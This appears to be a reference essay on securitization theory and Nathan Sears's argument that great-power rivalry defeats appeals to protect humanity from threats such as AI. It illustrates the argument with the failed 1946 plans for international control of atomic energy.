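# Framing AI as a threat to all humanity, and why great-power rivalry may defeat it

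## How an issue becomes a security threat, and for whom

In the study of international relations, macrosecuritization means presenting a danger as a threat to the survival of something larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole, so that people accept measures they would normally refuse. Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone are appeals of this kind, as were earlier warnings about nuclear war. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued from past cases that such appeals fail when great powers treat the same danger as a matter of national security. Great powers here are states strong enough that no worldwide security measure works without them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, count Sears's work among the first systematic attempts to think about security and risks to human existence together. Sears's work builds on a theory of how any issue becomes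 a matter of security.

### Claims, speakers and audiences

Securitization theory came out of a dispute in the 1980s between traditional scholars of security, who studied armies and states, and critics who wanted to add the economy, the environment and national identity. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, had some sympathy with the critics but thought their approach had no limit, because if every serious problem is a security problem, security covers all of politics. In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set a limit by defining security by a procedure instead of a subject matter. An issue becomes a security issue once somebody has successfully presented it as a question of survival. Scholars call this procedure securitization and the theory's inventors the Copenhagen School.

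*Greenland in Arctic Security* (Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, 2024) gives a compact account of the steps, and it is close to authoritative because Wæver helped develop the theory. A speaker with some standing declares that something people value, called the referent object, faces a threat to its existence. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures, which in a liberal democracy might mean secrecy, surveillance, closed borders, armed force or the suspension of ordinary debate and rights. Then the audience whose consent is needed, such as a legislature, a cabinet or the public, accepts that such measures may be necessary. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a securitizing move. The claim is a speech act, like a promise or a bet, because making it successfully changes what a government may do.

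Referent objects differ from one area of life to another. For soldiers, the referent object is usually the state. For a nationalist party, it may be a language or a way of life, and for a conservationist, a species. The theory sets no upper limit on a referent object's size, so humanity can be one.

Suppose a coal-fired power station stands near a border and its smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. The neighbour's government may protest, sue, or offer to pay for filters. If it bombed the power station, most people would think it had gone mad. Now suppose the country with the power station fires a missile across the border and kills five people. The neighbour's ministers would discuss an air strike on the launch site that same day.

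The difference lies in the claim that an audience will accept. The number of deaths cannot explain it, since the missile killed half as many people. After the missile, a prime minister can tell parliament that the state is under attack and ask for the air strike. The referent object in that speech is the state and its hold on its territory, more than the five dead. If the same prime minister called the smoke a slow massacre of the nation, parliament would probably not accept the claim.

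The Copenhagen School lists three "facilitating conditions" that help a move succeed. The first is the speaker's authority. A village doctor cannot call for an air strike as a prime minister can, even with good figures on lung disease. The second is the history of the threat. Missiles are easier to present as a threat than power stations because audiences already know missiles as weapons and power stations as sources of electricity. Third, the speaker needs to argue that survival is at stake, that a point of no return is near, and that there is a way out.

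E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginner's textbook, counts French president François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 as a successful securitization. In the chapter's account, his speeches declared the country at war, called the destruction of the Islamic State group a necessity, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. French forces then stepped up their strikes in Syria, and the police gained powers that remained controversial.

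Success is harder to define than that case suggests. Stritzel (2007) complained that the theory has internal tensions and is often too vague, and the audience's role is a good example. For Jacobsen and colleagues, the audience is decisive but passive, since a move fails only if the audience openly rejects it. E-IR sets a stricter test, requiring the audience to agree on the threat and also support extraordinary action. The two tests will usually give the same result for a missile strike, but they can give very different results for a threat to humanity, because almost anyone will accept a warning about extinction while no government does anything exceptional about it. Antony Blinken, at his confirmation hearing as US secretary of state in 2021, spoke of the existential threat of climate change. His statement counts as acceptance under the looser test but falls well short of the stricter one,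 which also requires support for extraordinary action.

### Acceptance is not proof

The theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat, not whether the threat is real. E-IR notes that scholars who study the securitization of the Islamic State group do not deny that it existed or organized attacks in Europe. They ask how leaders turned those attacks into a war, when the law could also have treated them as crimes.

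The harm an issue causes often does not match how readily people accept it as a security threat. Terrorism killed more people in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, when the IRA and similar groups were active, than Islamist attacks have killed there in recent times, yet the later attacks drew claims of unprecedented barbarity. *Emergency measures*, a 2024 article comparing terrorism with climate change, discusses a similar mismatch. Some of its authors had written on the "war on terror", and they recall that even in the early 2000s it was hard to justify putting terrorism ahead of the climate.

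So whether governments accept or reject the claim that AI threatens human survival is not evidence of whether the claim is true. Evidence about the danger has to come from other sources, such as how AI systems behave.

The theory also does not treat securitization as good in itself. Emergency politics leaves less room for scrutiny, and Wæver has said that he prefers desecuritization, his term for returning an issue to ordinary argument and bargaining. This often happens without anyone deciding on it, when a new threat displaces an old one. Only so many issues can be the most urgent at one time, so a claim on behalf of humanity has to compete for priority with claims on behalf of nations.

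### Why nations are easier to defend than humanity

For about its first decade, the Copenhagen School focused mostly on what it called the middle level of world politics, that of states and nations, between the individual and the world as a whole. Buzan and Wæver (2009) restate the reasons in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*. Groups at this level easily cast each other as threats. Speakers who want to protect individuals, or all of humanity, have trouble finding an audience.

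States and nations are easy to present as threatened partly because rivalry reinforces itself. When one country arms, its neighbour gains a reason to arm and a stronger sense of being a "we" with something to lose. The neighbour's response then has the same effect on the first country. States and nations are durable referent objects because other states and nations keep the fear alive. Humanity has no neighbour of its own kind. It also has no parliament, army or treasury, so anyone who speaks for it must persuade national audiences one at a time, and each audience already has its own nation to worry about.

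Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in a chapter of the volume that Jacobsen and colleagues edited, attribute the incomplete securitization of climate change to people seeing the harm as lying in the future and to the lack of an outside enemy causing it. They find an ingenious solution in Fridays For Future, the school-strike movement that Greta Thunberg began in 2018. Its speakers gave the threat a human face by casting their parents' generation as the adversary, which divided humanity by age rather than by country, the usual division in security claims.

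The preference for nations is an expectation about what usually happens, and Buzan and Wæver's 2009 article partly corrected it. They asked whether they had overlooked something between the state and the whole world, and proposed the concept of macrosecuritization. A macrosecuritization follows the same rules as any other securitization, with a speaker, a referent object, an audience and extraordinary measures, but its referent object is larger than a state and it organizes smaller security claims beneath it.

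They sorted such claims by what makes them universal, and arrived at four types:

- Inclusive universalisms are beliefs about the best way for everyone to live, such as liberalism, communism, Christianity or Islam. Believers treat a threat to the creed as a threat to mankind's future.
- Exclusive universalisms claim a right for one group to rule or rank above the rest, as Nazism did.
- Existing-order universalisms defend the shared institutions of international society, for instance the sovereignty of states.
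- Physical-threat universalisms rest on a danger to the bodies of people everywhere, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or a warming planet.

The AI extinction warning belongs to the last type. Unlike the others, a physical threat to everyone doesn't depend on a shared creed, because a communist and a liberal can both want to avoid being killed by the same thing. Creeds are a less dependable bond, even among their own believers. Buzan and Wæver observe that liberal democracies tend to recognize each other as alike, while each communist state tends to see only itself as the true representative of communism.

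### How a large claim orders smaller ones

The Cold War is the standard example of a macrosecuritization. For some forty years the struggle between East and West told governments which local quarrels mattered and what they were about. A civil war in Vietnam had causes of its own, in colonial rule and in land, but American leaders fought there because they placed it inside the larger contest with communism. (Vietnam did become communist, in 1975, and it was the Soviet Union that collapsed sixteen years later. Audiences can accept a threat as existential and be wrong.)

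The larger claim could also suppress smaller ones. When the Second World War ended, the United States declined to take its troops out of Greenland, which belonged to Denmark. This was a plain threat to Danish sovereignty, and Jacobsen and colleagues remark that Denmark might have been expected to treat it as one. Instead, the Danish government signed a defence agreement in 1951 that upheld its sovereignty on paper but gave the American military unlimited access in practice. Building the air base at Thule also led to the forced relocation of the local Inughuit, which endangered their hunting households and their identity as a people, but their claim to protection ranked very low within the logic of the Cold War.

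Narrow security claims can also contribute to broader ones. In *Extraordinary Measures*, Romaniuk and Webb (2015) describe the American "war on terror" as a monolithic threat that grew out of many smaller, more specialized security claims. Kristensen and Mortensgaard find the same pattern in Greenland, where each local danger from melting ice, whether to a hunter or a coastal town, strengthens the claim that climate change is a global threat.

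Macrosecuritizations vary along three dimensions: the level of the referent object, the comprehensiveness of the claim (how far it orders or crowds out other security claims) and the degree of support it enjoys. These can vary independently. The Cold War dominated nearly all other security claims without having all of humanity as its referent object. Climate change has a far larger referent object, close to the whole planet, yet Buzan and Wæver judged in 2009 that it was only partly comprehensive and had not produced the urgency typical of security.

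Buzan and Wæver call a set of interlocking security claims a constellation. They use the word as a reminder that a state is always secure or insecure in relation to somebody or something. For the argument about AI, the most important feature of a constellation is how its claims connect.

States' security concerns are sometimes connected by a shared threat. Denmark and Norway both feared the Soviet Union, so Norwegian defences made Danes feel safer. In other cases, states threaten each other. The United States and the Soviet Union each built missiles because the other had them. This can happen even when neither side wants a war. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the mechanism, called the security dilemma. One state acts to make itself safer, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend itself or attack, they take precautions, and everyone ends up less safe.

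During the Cold War, shared threats held each bloc together, while a mutual threat divided the blocs. Speakers could present nuclear weapons as a danger common to Americans and Russians, which supported joint restraint, or as a danger from the other side, which supported a larger arsenal. The physical properties of the bomb did not determine which framing was right.

AI invites the same two accounts. Somebody who fears that people will lose control of very capable systems, or that such systems will help someone build a weapon that spreads without limit, can name humanity as the thing to protect and the technology as the threat. This humanity framing goes with a moratorium or some form of international control. Somebody who expects the same systems to decide wars and dominate economies can name the nation as the thing to protect and a rival state as the threat. This national security framing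 goes with a crash programme to build the systems before the rival does. The two may agree entirely about how powerful the technology will become, and the more powerful they expect it to be, the stronger both of their cases look. The United States and China face a common threat under the humanity framing, whereas under the national security framing they threaten each other. An official in either country can believe both framings, but a government cannot pursue a moratorium and a crash programme at the same time.

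## Why great-power rivalry is said to defeat appeals to humanity

Sears tried to explain which of the two framings governments act on in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended it in October 2022 and died in a fire in Montreal five months later, before he could turn it into a book. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the dissertation's abstract, which outlines the argument. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by Haydn Belfield (2023), a colleague at Cambridge, describes the puzzle of why the great powers have agreed that some dangers, such as biological weapons, threaten humanity and call for extraordinary action, but have not agreed about others, such as climate change or AI.

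### From a missing authority to a race

Sears starts from the premise that humanity has no institutions of its own. The United Nations Security Council probably comes closest to a body that could declare an emergency for everyone and act on it, but any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. The great powers therefore decide whether anything happens, so an appeal on behalf of humanity has to persuade them.

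Inside each great power, the humanity framing, which calls for joint restraint, then competes with the national security framing, which calls for a lead over the rival. Sears thought the great powers could reach a consensus if the humanity framing prevailed, but that rivalry would dominate if the national security framing did, so that "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

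Although the abstract does not put it this way, the national security framing has an advantage. A race can begin when that framing prevails in just one great power, because that state's preparations then give the others a reason to fear it, whereas a consensus needs the humanity framing to prevail in every great power whose cooperation matters.

In a separate paper, Sears proposed that the lack of such an authority could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere when it seems likely to exist. He suggested that civilizations may learn how to destroy themselves before they build the political institutions that could stop them.

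He calls the bad outcome macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. The definition excludes warnings from people without such a claim and warnings that offer no hope of survival. Even if every head of government made a solemn declaration, it would still be a failure if the danger remained as large as before.

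Sears's test is harder to pass than either of the tests for audience acceptance that securitization scholars use, because it depends on results. He also gives up the theory's neutrality about whether a threat is real, since nobody can judge whether a response was sufficient without some view of how large the danger was. Belfield raised a related difficulty when he doubted whether the 1972 convention against biological weapons should count as a success, because the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever.

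### Which states get to decide

Scholars have usually identified great powers by their armies, wealth or standing. In a 2021 paper, Sears proposed instead that a state is a great power if its national capabilities pose an existential threat to humanity. He applied this test to eight states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), considering nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified.

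The result is not obvious, because France, India and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons and Germany and Japan have large economies, yet none of them qualified. Sears also concluded that the three states that contribute most to the danger have a greater duty to manage it, and that any management would depend on them.

Sears's criterion fits the theory well in one respect, because a state that could end humanity by itself can wreck any agreement it stays out of. But a state can have the power to block an agreement without the power to destroy humanity. The Netherlands would not count as a great power on Sears's test, yet its government could considerably help or hinder a worldwide limit on AI, because the dominant maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips is based there. For AI, the criterion is also partly a forecast, because it ranks states by harm that their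 systems might one day do.

### What tips a government towards one framing

Sears named three variables that influence which framing prevails among the great powers: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much power domestic actors have over the relevant audiences and what those actors want, and what political leaders believe about threats. The abstract doesn't specify the direction of each variable's effect, so the predictions below are inferences from the rest of the argument.

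The humanity framing should do better when the distribution of power is stable. When the ranking of the great powers looks settled, a government can accept limits without much fear of losing its place. When one state is rising quickly, or a new weapon might change the ranking, governments fear that any limit will put them at a disadvantage. A strong agreement reached while power was shifting fast would be evidence against this prediction, as would a failure to reach one among great powers whose positions were secure.

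A new technology can itself upset the distribution of power. If AI turns out to be as powerful as both framings assume, whoever leads in it may overtake everyone else. The same power that makes AI worth warning about would then make the ranking of great powers unstable. Under Sears's theory, the most important warnings about technology would therefore be poorly received.

Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, also gives the distribution of capabilities a large role, but his explanation does not involve competing framings. He argues that uncertainty and the distribution of material capacities create a severe collective action problem for any novel technology, in which states fail to cooperate even though all would gain from it. The problem eases with time, but by then the technology has become entrenched. Rabitz would therefore expect early agreements to be weak regardless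 of rhetoric. Sears leaves room for an early agreement if the humanity framing wins the argument. A robust early agreement on a new technology would favour Sears's account, but a string of early failures would fit both.

Governments hear from armed services, ministries, weapons laboratories, companies and scientists, which have unequal access and different things to gain. The national security framing should prevail where the people who most influence the leader would benefit from a race, and the humanity framing should do better where scientists or officials who favour restraint have influence. Power matters as well as interests, so physicists with every reason to want restraint may still lose to a general who attends the meetings. It would count against Sears's argument if a government accepted strict limits over the united opposition of its military and industry, or raced against the advice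 of its most influential advisers.

The nuclear record suggests that appeals to humanity can't count on public pressure, because people can accept that a danger is existential without pressing anyone to act. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the atomic bomb, builds on Sears's argument. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, draws on surveys from the Cold War and later in which many Americans and Russians gave nuclear war a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues found two reasons for this. People thought they could do nothing about nuclear war, and they saw it as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were immediate problems.

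**Leaders' beliefs.** Leaders should be open to an agreement if they think the common danger is real and that their rival thinks so too, but not if they mainly see a hostile rival. The 2026 summary gives an example from the start of the nuclear age, when leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

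Rivals can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. The belief still helped justify a larger American arsenal.

A leader who sincerely feared the common danger, trusted the rival to some extent, and raced anyway would be evidence against this variable. Such a leader is hard to identify because public speeches are poor evidence of belief. Whatever they believe, presidents have good reason to talk about the enemy once they have decided to build a weapon, or about humanity if they want to slow a rival down. Private records are better evidence, but historians mostly don't have them for recent decisions.

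Timing is also a problem. The 2026 article links nuclear weapons to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can most easily control a technology when it is new, but do not yet agree on its dangers. By the time they agree, institutions have grown up around the technology and it is hard to remove. If this is right, leaders may change their beliefs too late for the change to have the effect that Sears's theory predicts.

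Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, suggests a cause that Sears's three variables do not obviously cover. States seek a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call ontological security, and nuclear weapons have become part of a nuclear power's identity. Disarming would threaten that identity, even where keeping the weapons endangers the state's physical survival. A leader could therefore fully accept the danger, not especially fear the rival, and still refuse to disarm.

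According to the abstract, macrosecuritization fails when the three conditions favour the national security framing, but it gives no weights for cases in which the conditions disagree. Suppose that power is stable and leaders fear the technology, but the military wants to build it. The theory could be made to fit either outcome afterwards. This is a reasonable concern about any theory with several causes and only a handful of cases, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that existing explanations of such failures are scattered and ad hoc. To avoid the problem, researchers need to establish which framing prevailed from evidence other than the outcome. Otherwise, any failed appeal would count as proof that national security defeated it, and the theory could not be falsified.

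### How defending the nation can add to the danger

So far the national security framing has appeared as an obstacle to states acting on a common danger. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020), the article that Hobson and Corry were answering, had already made the stronger claim that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

The article deals with threats from human activity that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Sears compared "human security", which protects individuals, with national security, which protects the state. He found serious limitations in both and proposed a third approach to security policy, existential security, which would protect humankind as a whole.

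Another of Sears's articles, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, shows most clearly why national security fares so badly. It argues that the physical means of destruction available in a given age determine what kinds of protection can work. A city wall is a sensible defence against cavalry but a poor one against heavy artillery. Sears thought that war, military force and the balance of power likewise stopped being reliable protection once people could destroy all of humanity. No nation would survive such a catastrophe, so the survival of each depends on the restraint of the others. A government that responds by arming itself adds to the means of killing everyone, including its own citizens.

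Nuclear deterrence is the clearest example, because it protects a state by keeping weapons that could cause a catastrophe ready for use. Lewis-Jones cites a 2024 war game of a US-China conflict over Taiwan. The players ran it 15 times, and 3 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. A war game is weak evidence of how often real wars would end that way, but it shows how a series of choices, each defensible as protecting one's own side, could end in disaster for both.

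Defenders of deterrence have a serious reply. Many people credit nuclear weapons with making major wars rarer, and the 2026 article on the bomb accepts that this perception helps explain why the weapons still exist. If deterrence prevents wars that would have killed tens of millions, a national security policy has reduced one large danger while creating a larger but less likely one. Whether that is a good trade depends on the probabilities and on how long deterrence has to last. The reply would defeat a claim that national security always worsens the danger, but not Sears's claim that it *could*.

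Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's assumption that security works by the same logic whatever is being protected, so that humankind could take the place of the state. They point out that the modern idea of security developed around sovereign states facing enemies, and that people may keep thinking in those terms when they apply it to the planet. If so, a government might win acceptance for protecting humanity and then use the methods of national defence to do it.

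### The choice in numbers

The illustration that follows is this reference's own, not Sears's, and all its numbers are invented. A state must decide whether to race to build a dangerous technology or to hold back under an agreement with its rival. If it holds back, the rival may defect and get ahead. If it races, it adds to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The state races when

*p* × *F* > *c* × *K*

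Here *p* is the chance that the rival defects, *F* is the loss from falling behind, *c* is how much racing adds to the chance of catastrophe, and *K* is the loss from catastrophe. A loss of 100 stands for the destruction of one's own nation.

| | Humanity framing | National security framing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival defects (*p*) | 30% | 90% |
| Loss from falling behind (*F*) | 10 | 80 |
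| Added chance of catastrophe (*c*) | 5% | 2% |
| Loss from catastrophe (*K*) | 1,000 | 100 |
| *p* × *F* | 3 | 72 |
| *c* × *K* | 50 | 2 |
| Choice | Hold back | Race |

All four numbers change with the framing. An official who sees the rival as a fellow potential victim expects it to keep an agreement more often than one who sees it as an enemy. To this official, falling behind means losing influence and markets rather than something close to conquest. This official is also watching the technology and sees more ways for it to go wrong, while one who sees an enemy trusts the nation's own engineers to be careful. The official who sees a fellow victim also counts everyone who would die, not only compatriots.

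Suppose scientists convince the second official that racing adds 5% to the chance of catastrophe, not 2%, and that foreign lives count too. The right-hand side of the inequality rises from 2 to 50, but the left-hand side is still 72, so the official still races. To change the decision, the scientists would also have to change something on the left, where both numbers concern the rival. For example, if inspections cut the chance of undetected defection from 90% to 30%, the left-hand side falls to 24 and the official holds back.

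With other numbers, the evidence about the danger might have been enough by itself to keep a government from racing. But whatever the numbers, research on how dangerous a technology is affects only the right-hand side of the inequality. A government can accept all of that research and still race because it fears the other state, which is a simple version of the mechanism Sears describes.

The chance of defection can also change, because each government estimates it from what the other is doing and acts on that estimate. If both start by putting the chance at 90%, both race, and each then has good evidence that it was right about the other.

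The two framings may not be opposites. Lewis-Jones argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security, since a nuclear catastrophe would destroy the state along with everything else. If only the last loss in the humanity column changes, from 1,000 to 100, so that the government cares only about its own citizens, the comparison becomes 3 against 5 and the state still holds back. A purely selfish state can therefore choose restraint, provided that it does not expect its rival to cheat and does not regard second place as ruin. In this example, the government's view of its rival matters more than how much it cares about people in other countries.

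But that result is fragile, because the people who decide may be gone before the catastrophe. The 2026 summary makes this point about nuclear deterrence, which mostly benefits present citizens and their leaders while later generations carry much of the risk. If the 5% is spread evenly over twenty years and the leader has four years left in office, only 1 percentage point falls within the leader's term. If the rival would pull ahead within the same four years, the comparison becomes 3 against 1, and the selfish state races. The next leader, with another four years to serve, would face much the same calculation.

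## Atomic energy, 1942 to 1949: international control proposed and lost

In the 1940s, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb, its government had to decide whether to keep its lead or give the technology up to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a rare moment when influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly. The study covers Washington in more detail than Moscow because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

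### Warnings in secret

By 1942 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was under way. Britain later joined it as a junior partner. Neither government told the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, about the project. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviets and to start negotiating over control of the bomb before an arms race began.

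Bohr wanted to protect all countries from an arms race. His audience was Roosevelt and Churchill, and he persuaded neither. Roosevelt disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, so Bohr left thinking he had made an impression, but he had mostly given the president the idea that he might be a security risk. Churchill said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Churchill wanted to protect the Anglo-American secret, and he saw Bohr as a threat to it.

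Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, gave similar advice from inside the government. In September 1944 they warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and they proposed sharing basic science and international inspections. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need much longer, and from late 1945 he usually said twenty years.

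The estimates mattered because a government that expects a twenty-year monopoly has little reason to bargain it away. But nobody compared them properly. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, while Groves won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen his secret information. Part of his confidence came from an American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, a state secret he would not mention. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

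### The scientists go public

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the argument became public. Atomic scientists formed campaign groups, gave interviews and radio talks, and founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn of the weapon's effects. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby. The scientists wanted to protect people everywhere from atomic war, and they could now appeal to the American public and Congress, a much larger audience than before.

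In a September 1945 survey, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October, 67% said the leading countries should agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported international control through the UN Security Council. Many people accepted the scientists' warning and would have welcomed a promise not to use the bomb, but few wanted to share the secret or control of it. The scientists' appeal therefore passed the looser test of audience acceptance but failed the stricter one.

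Public concern still affected policy. Domestic pressure led President Truman to commit the United States to the principle of international control in late 1945, before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Byrnes came to support the idea after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage over Soviet diplomats. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the UN General Assembly authorized it in January 1946.

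### A plan to take the bomb away from nations

Byrnes then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee consulted a group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, was the most detailed American proposal for international control.

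The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would not work. If countries could lawfully run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. The report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN should own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still build power stations and do peaceful research, using fuel from the authority. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

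The authority would spread its plants across several countries, in a "strategic balance", so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages, with the bombs last.

The plan had a serious technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped to make reactor fuel useless for weapons by adding another isotope, a process he called denaturing. Groves and several scientists rightly attacked the idea soon after the report came out. The report also left open whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or given to the UN.

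Despite its faults, the report was an official version of the humanity framing, since it treated dangerous atomic technology in the hands of any nation, including the United States, as the threat. But it needed the backing of the State Department and then the president, and the timing was bad. News of a Soviet spy ring had broken in February. That month George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent his "Long Telegram", which argued that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. Support for international control fell among both the public and officials.

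### What Baruch changed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote important parts of it.

He opened the negotiations on 14 June 1946 in the language of human survival. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", he told the commission, in words that the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) quotes. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal five days later that would have made violations a "crime against humanity". Both men spoke on behalf of humanity, but their terms were very different:

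| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them all | The authority runs dangerous plants; private firms keep most mining and refining | No international ownership |
| Punishment for violations | None set out | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Whatever each country's own law provides |
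| Security Council veto | No change proposed | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |
| Early steps | Set up the authority and exchange information in stages | Survey Soviet resources | Ban the bomb |
| American bombs | The US gives them up last | The US gives them up last | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips: American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch's plan would have made it disclose both the research and the deposits at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

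Baruch put more effort into abolishing the formal veto, though several critics, including Acheson and Wallace, thought the veto hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could decide whether to go to war regardless of what happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

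So his speech presented atomic war as a threat to humanity, but his terms mainly protected the United States from Soviet cheating. The Soviet terms likewise favored the Soviet Union, since they would have disarmed the United States within months without providing a strong means of finding out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of course slides, suggests that the Baruch Plan's focus on attacks on cities encouraged tight controls but also intense fear of the Soviets, which made it impractical to agree on any controls. This is plausible, since a warning about what bombs do to cities can easily make people think about who might drop them. But the slides give little evidence that this happened, and Americans had many other reasons to distrust the Soviets in 1946, including the spy ring and disputes over Iran and Poland.

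By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda value. Historians think the Soviet government was doing the same and also hoped to learn about the American programme. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called Baruch "conceited" and "short-witted" in front of the UN General Assembly.

In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the abstentions amounted to a veto. The plan needed the consent of both the American and Soviet governments, and neither was willing to accept terms that the other could accept.

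Neither country had paused its bomb programme during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### How well Sears's variables fit

Sears's theory predicts that international control will fail when the distribution of power is unstable, as it was here. The United States had a new weapon, and the Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe. But many American officials opposed international control because they thought their lead was safe, not because they feared losing it. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Few people checked whether this was plausible. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by Carl Shulman that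 the Soviet economy's annual output was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

A government confident that it is far ahead may therefore be less willing to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, since each could then have given up similar things at similar times. In 1946, equality seems to have mattered more than stability.

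The scientists had public respect but no place in Truman's inner circle. After meeting Oppenheimer in October 1945, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance. The scientists also spent much of their effort on a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Byrnes left sceptical congressmen out of his early diplomacy, and they undermined it.

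Groves had better access to the president, and he controlled the information. The secrecy was strict enough to confuse the armed forces too. A January 1946 war plan assumed that the Air Corps would have 196 atomic bombs, but the whole country had about 7 at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Some officials also wanted to keep the public from learning too much about the bomb's effects. One report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that impressing the horrors of future wars on Americans could endanger national security, because people living in police states would not hear the same thing.

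All this helps explain the American offer but not the Soviet refusal, because Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy largely by himself and faced little domestic opposition.

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, changed his mind several times. In December 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize its government in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had decided that Moscow would never agree to this and that the danger was too great to wait, so he proposed a direct agreement between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials near the end of their careers may find such proposals easier to make, because they risk little and may leave a legacy.

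Truman was attracted to international control in early 1946, but lost interest once he became convinced that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. There is no sign that he had come to think the bomb less dangerous. In July 1948 he privately told Lilienthal and a few generals that the United States should not use the bomb "unless we absolutely have to", according to Bunk's *For Decades, a Treaty Contained the Threat of Nuclear Weapons*, but the American stockpile kept growing.

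Oppenheimer is the clearest example of rivalry defeating the framing of a threat to all humanity, because hardly anyone could accuse him of underestimating the bomb. He was the main author of the original plan for international control, but in 1947 he met Baruch's successor to ask that the United States withdraw from the negotiations. He had decided that the Soviet Union could not be a partner. His change of position suggests that better knowledge of the danger would probably not have been enough to save the plan.

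Stalin's beliefs are harder to establish. After August 1945 he committed himself fully to building a bomb, did not appear to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his own bombs. This evidence fits both a leader who saw only a rival and one who did not believe in the common danger.

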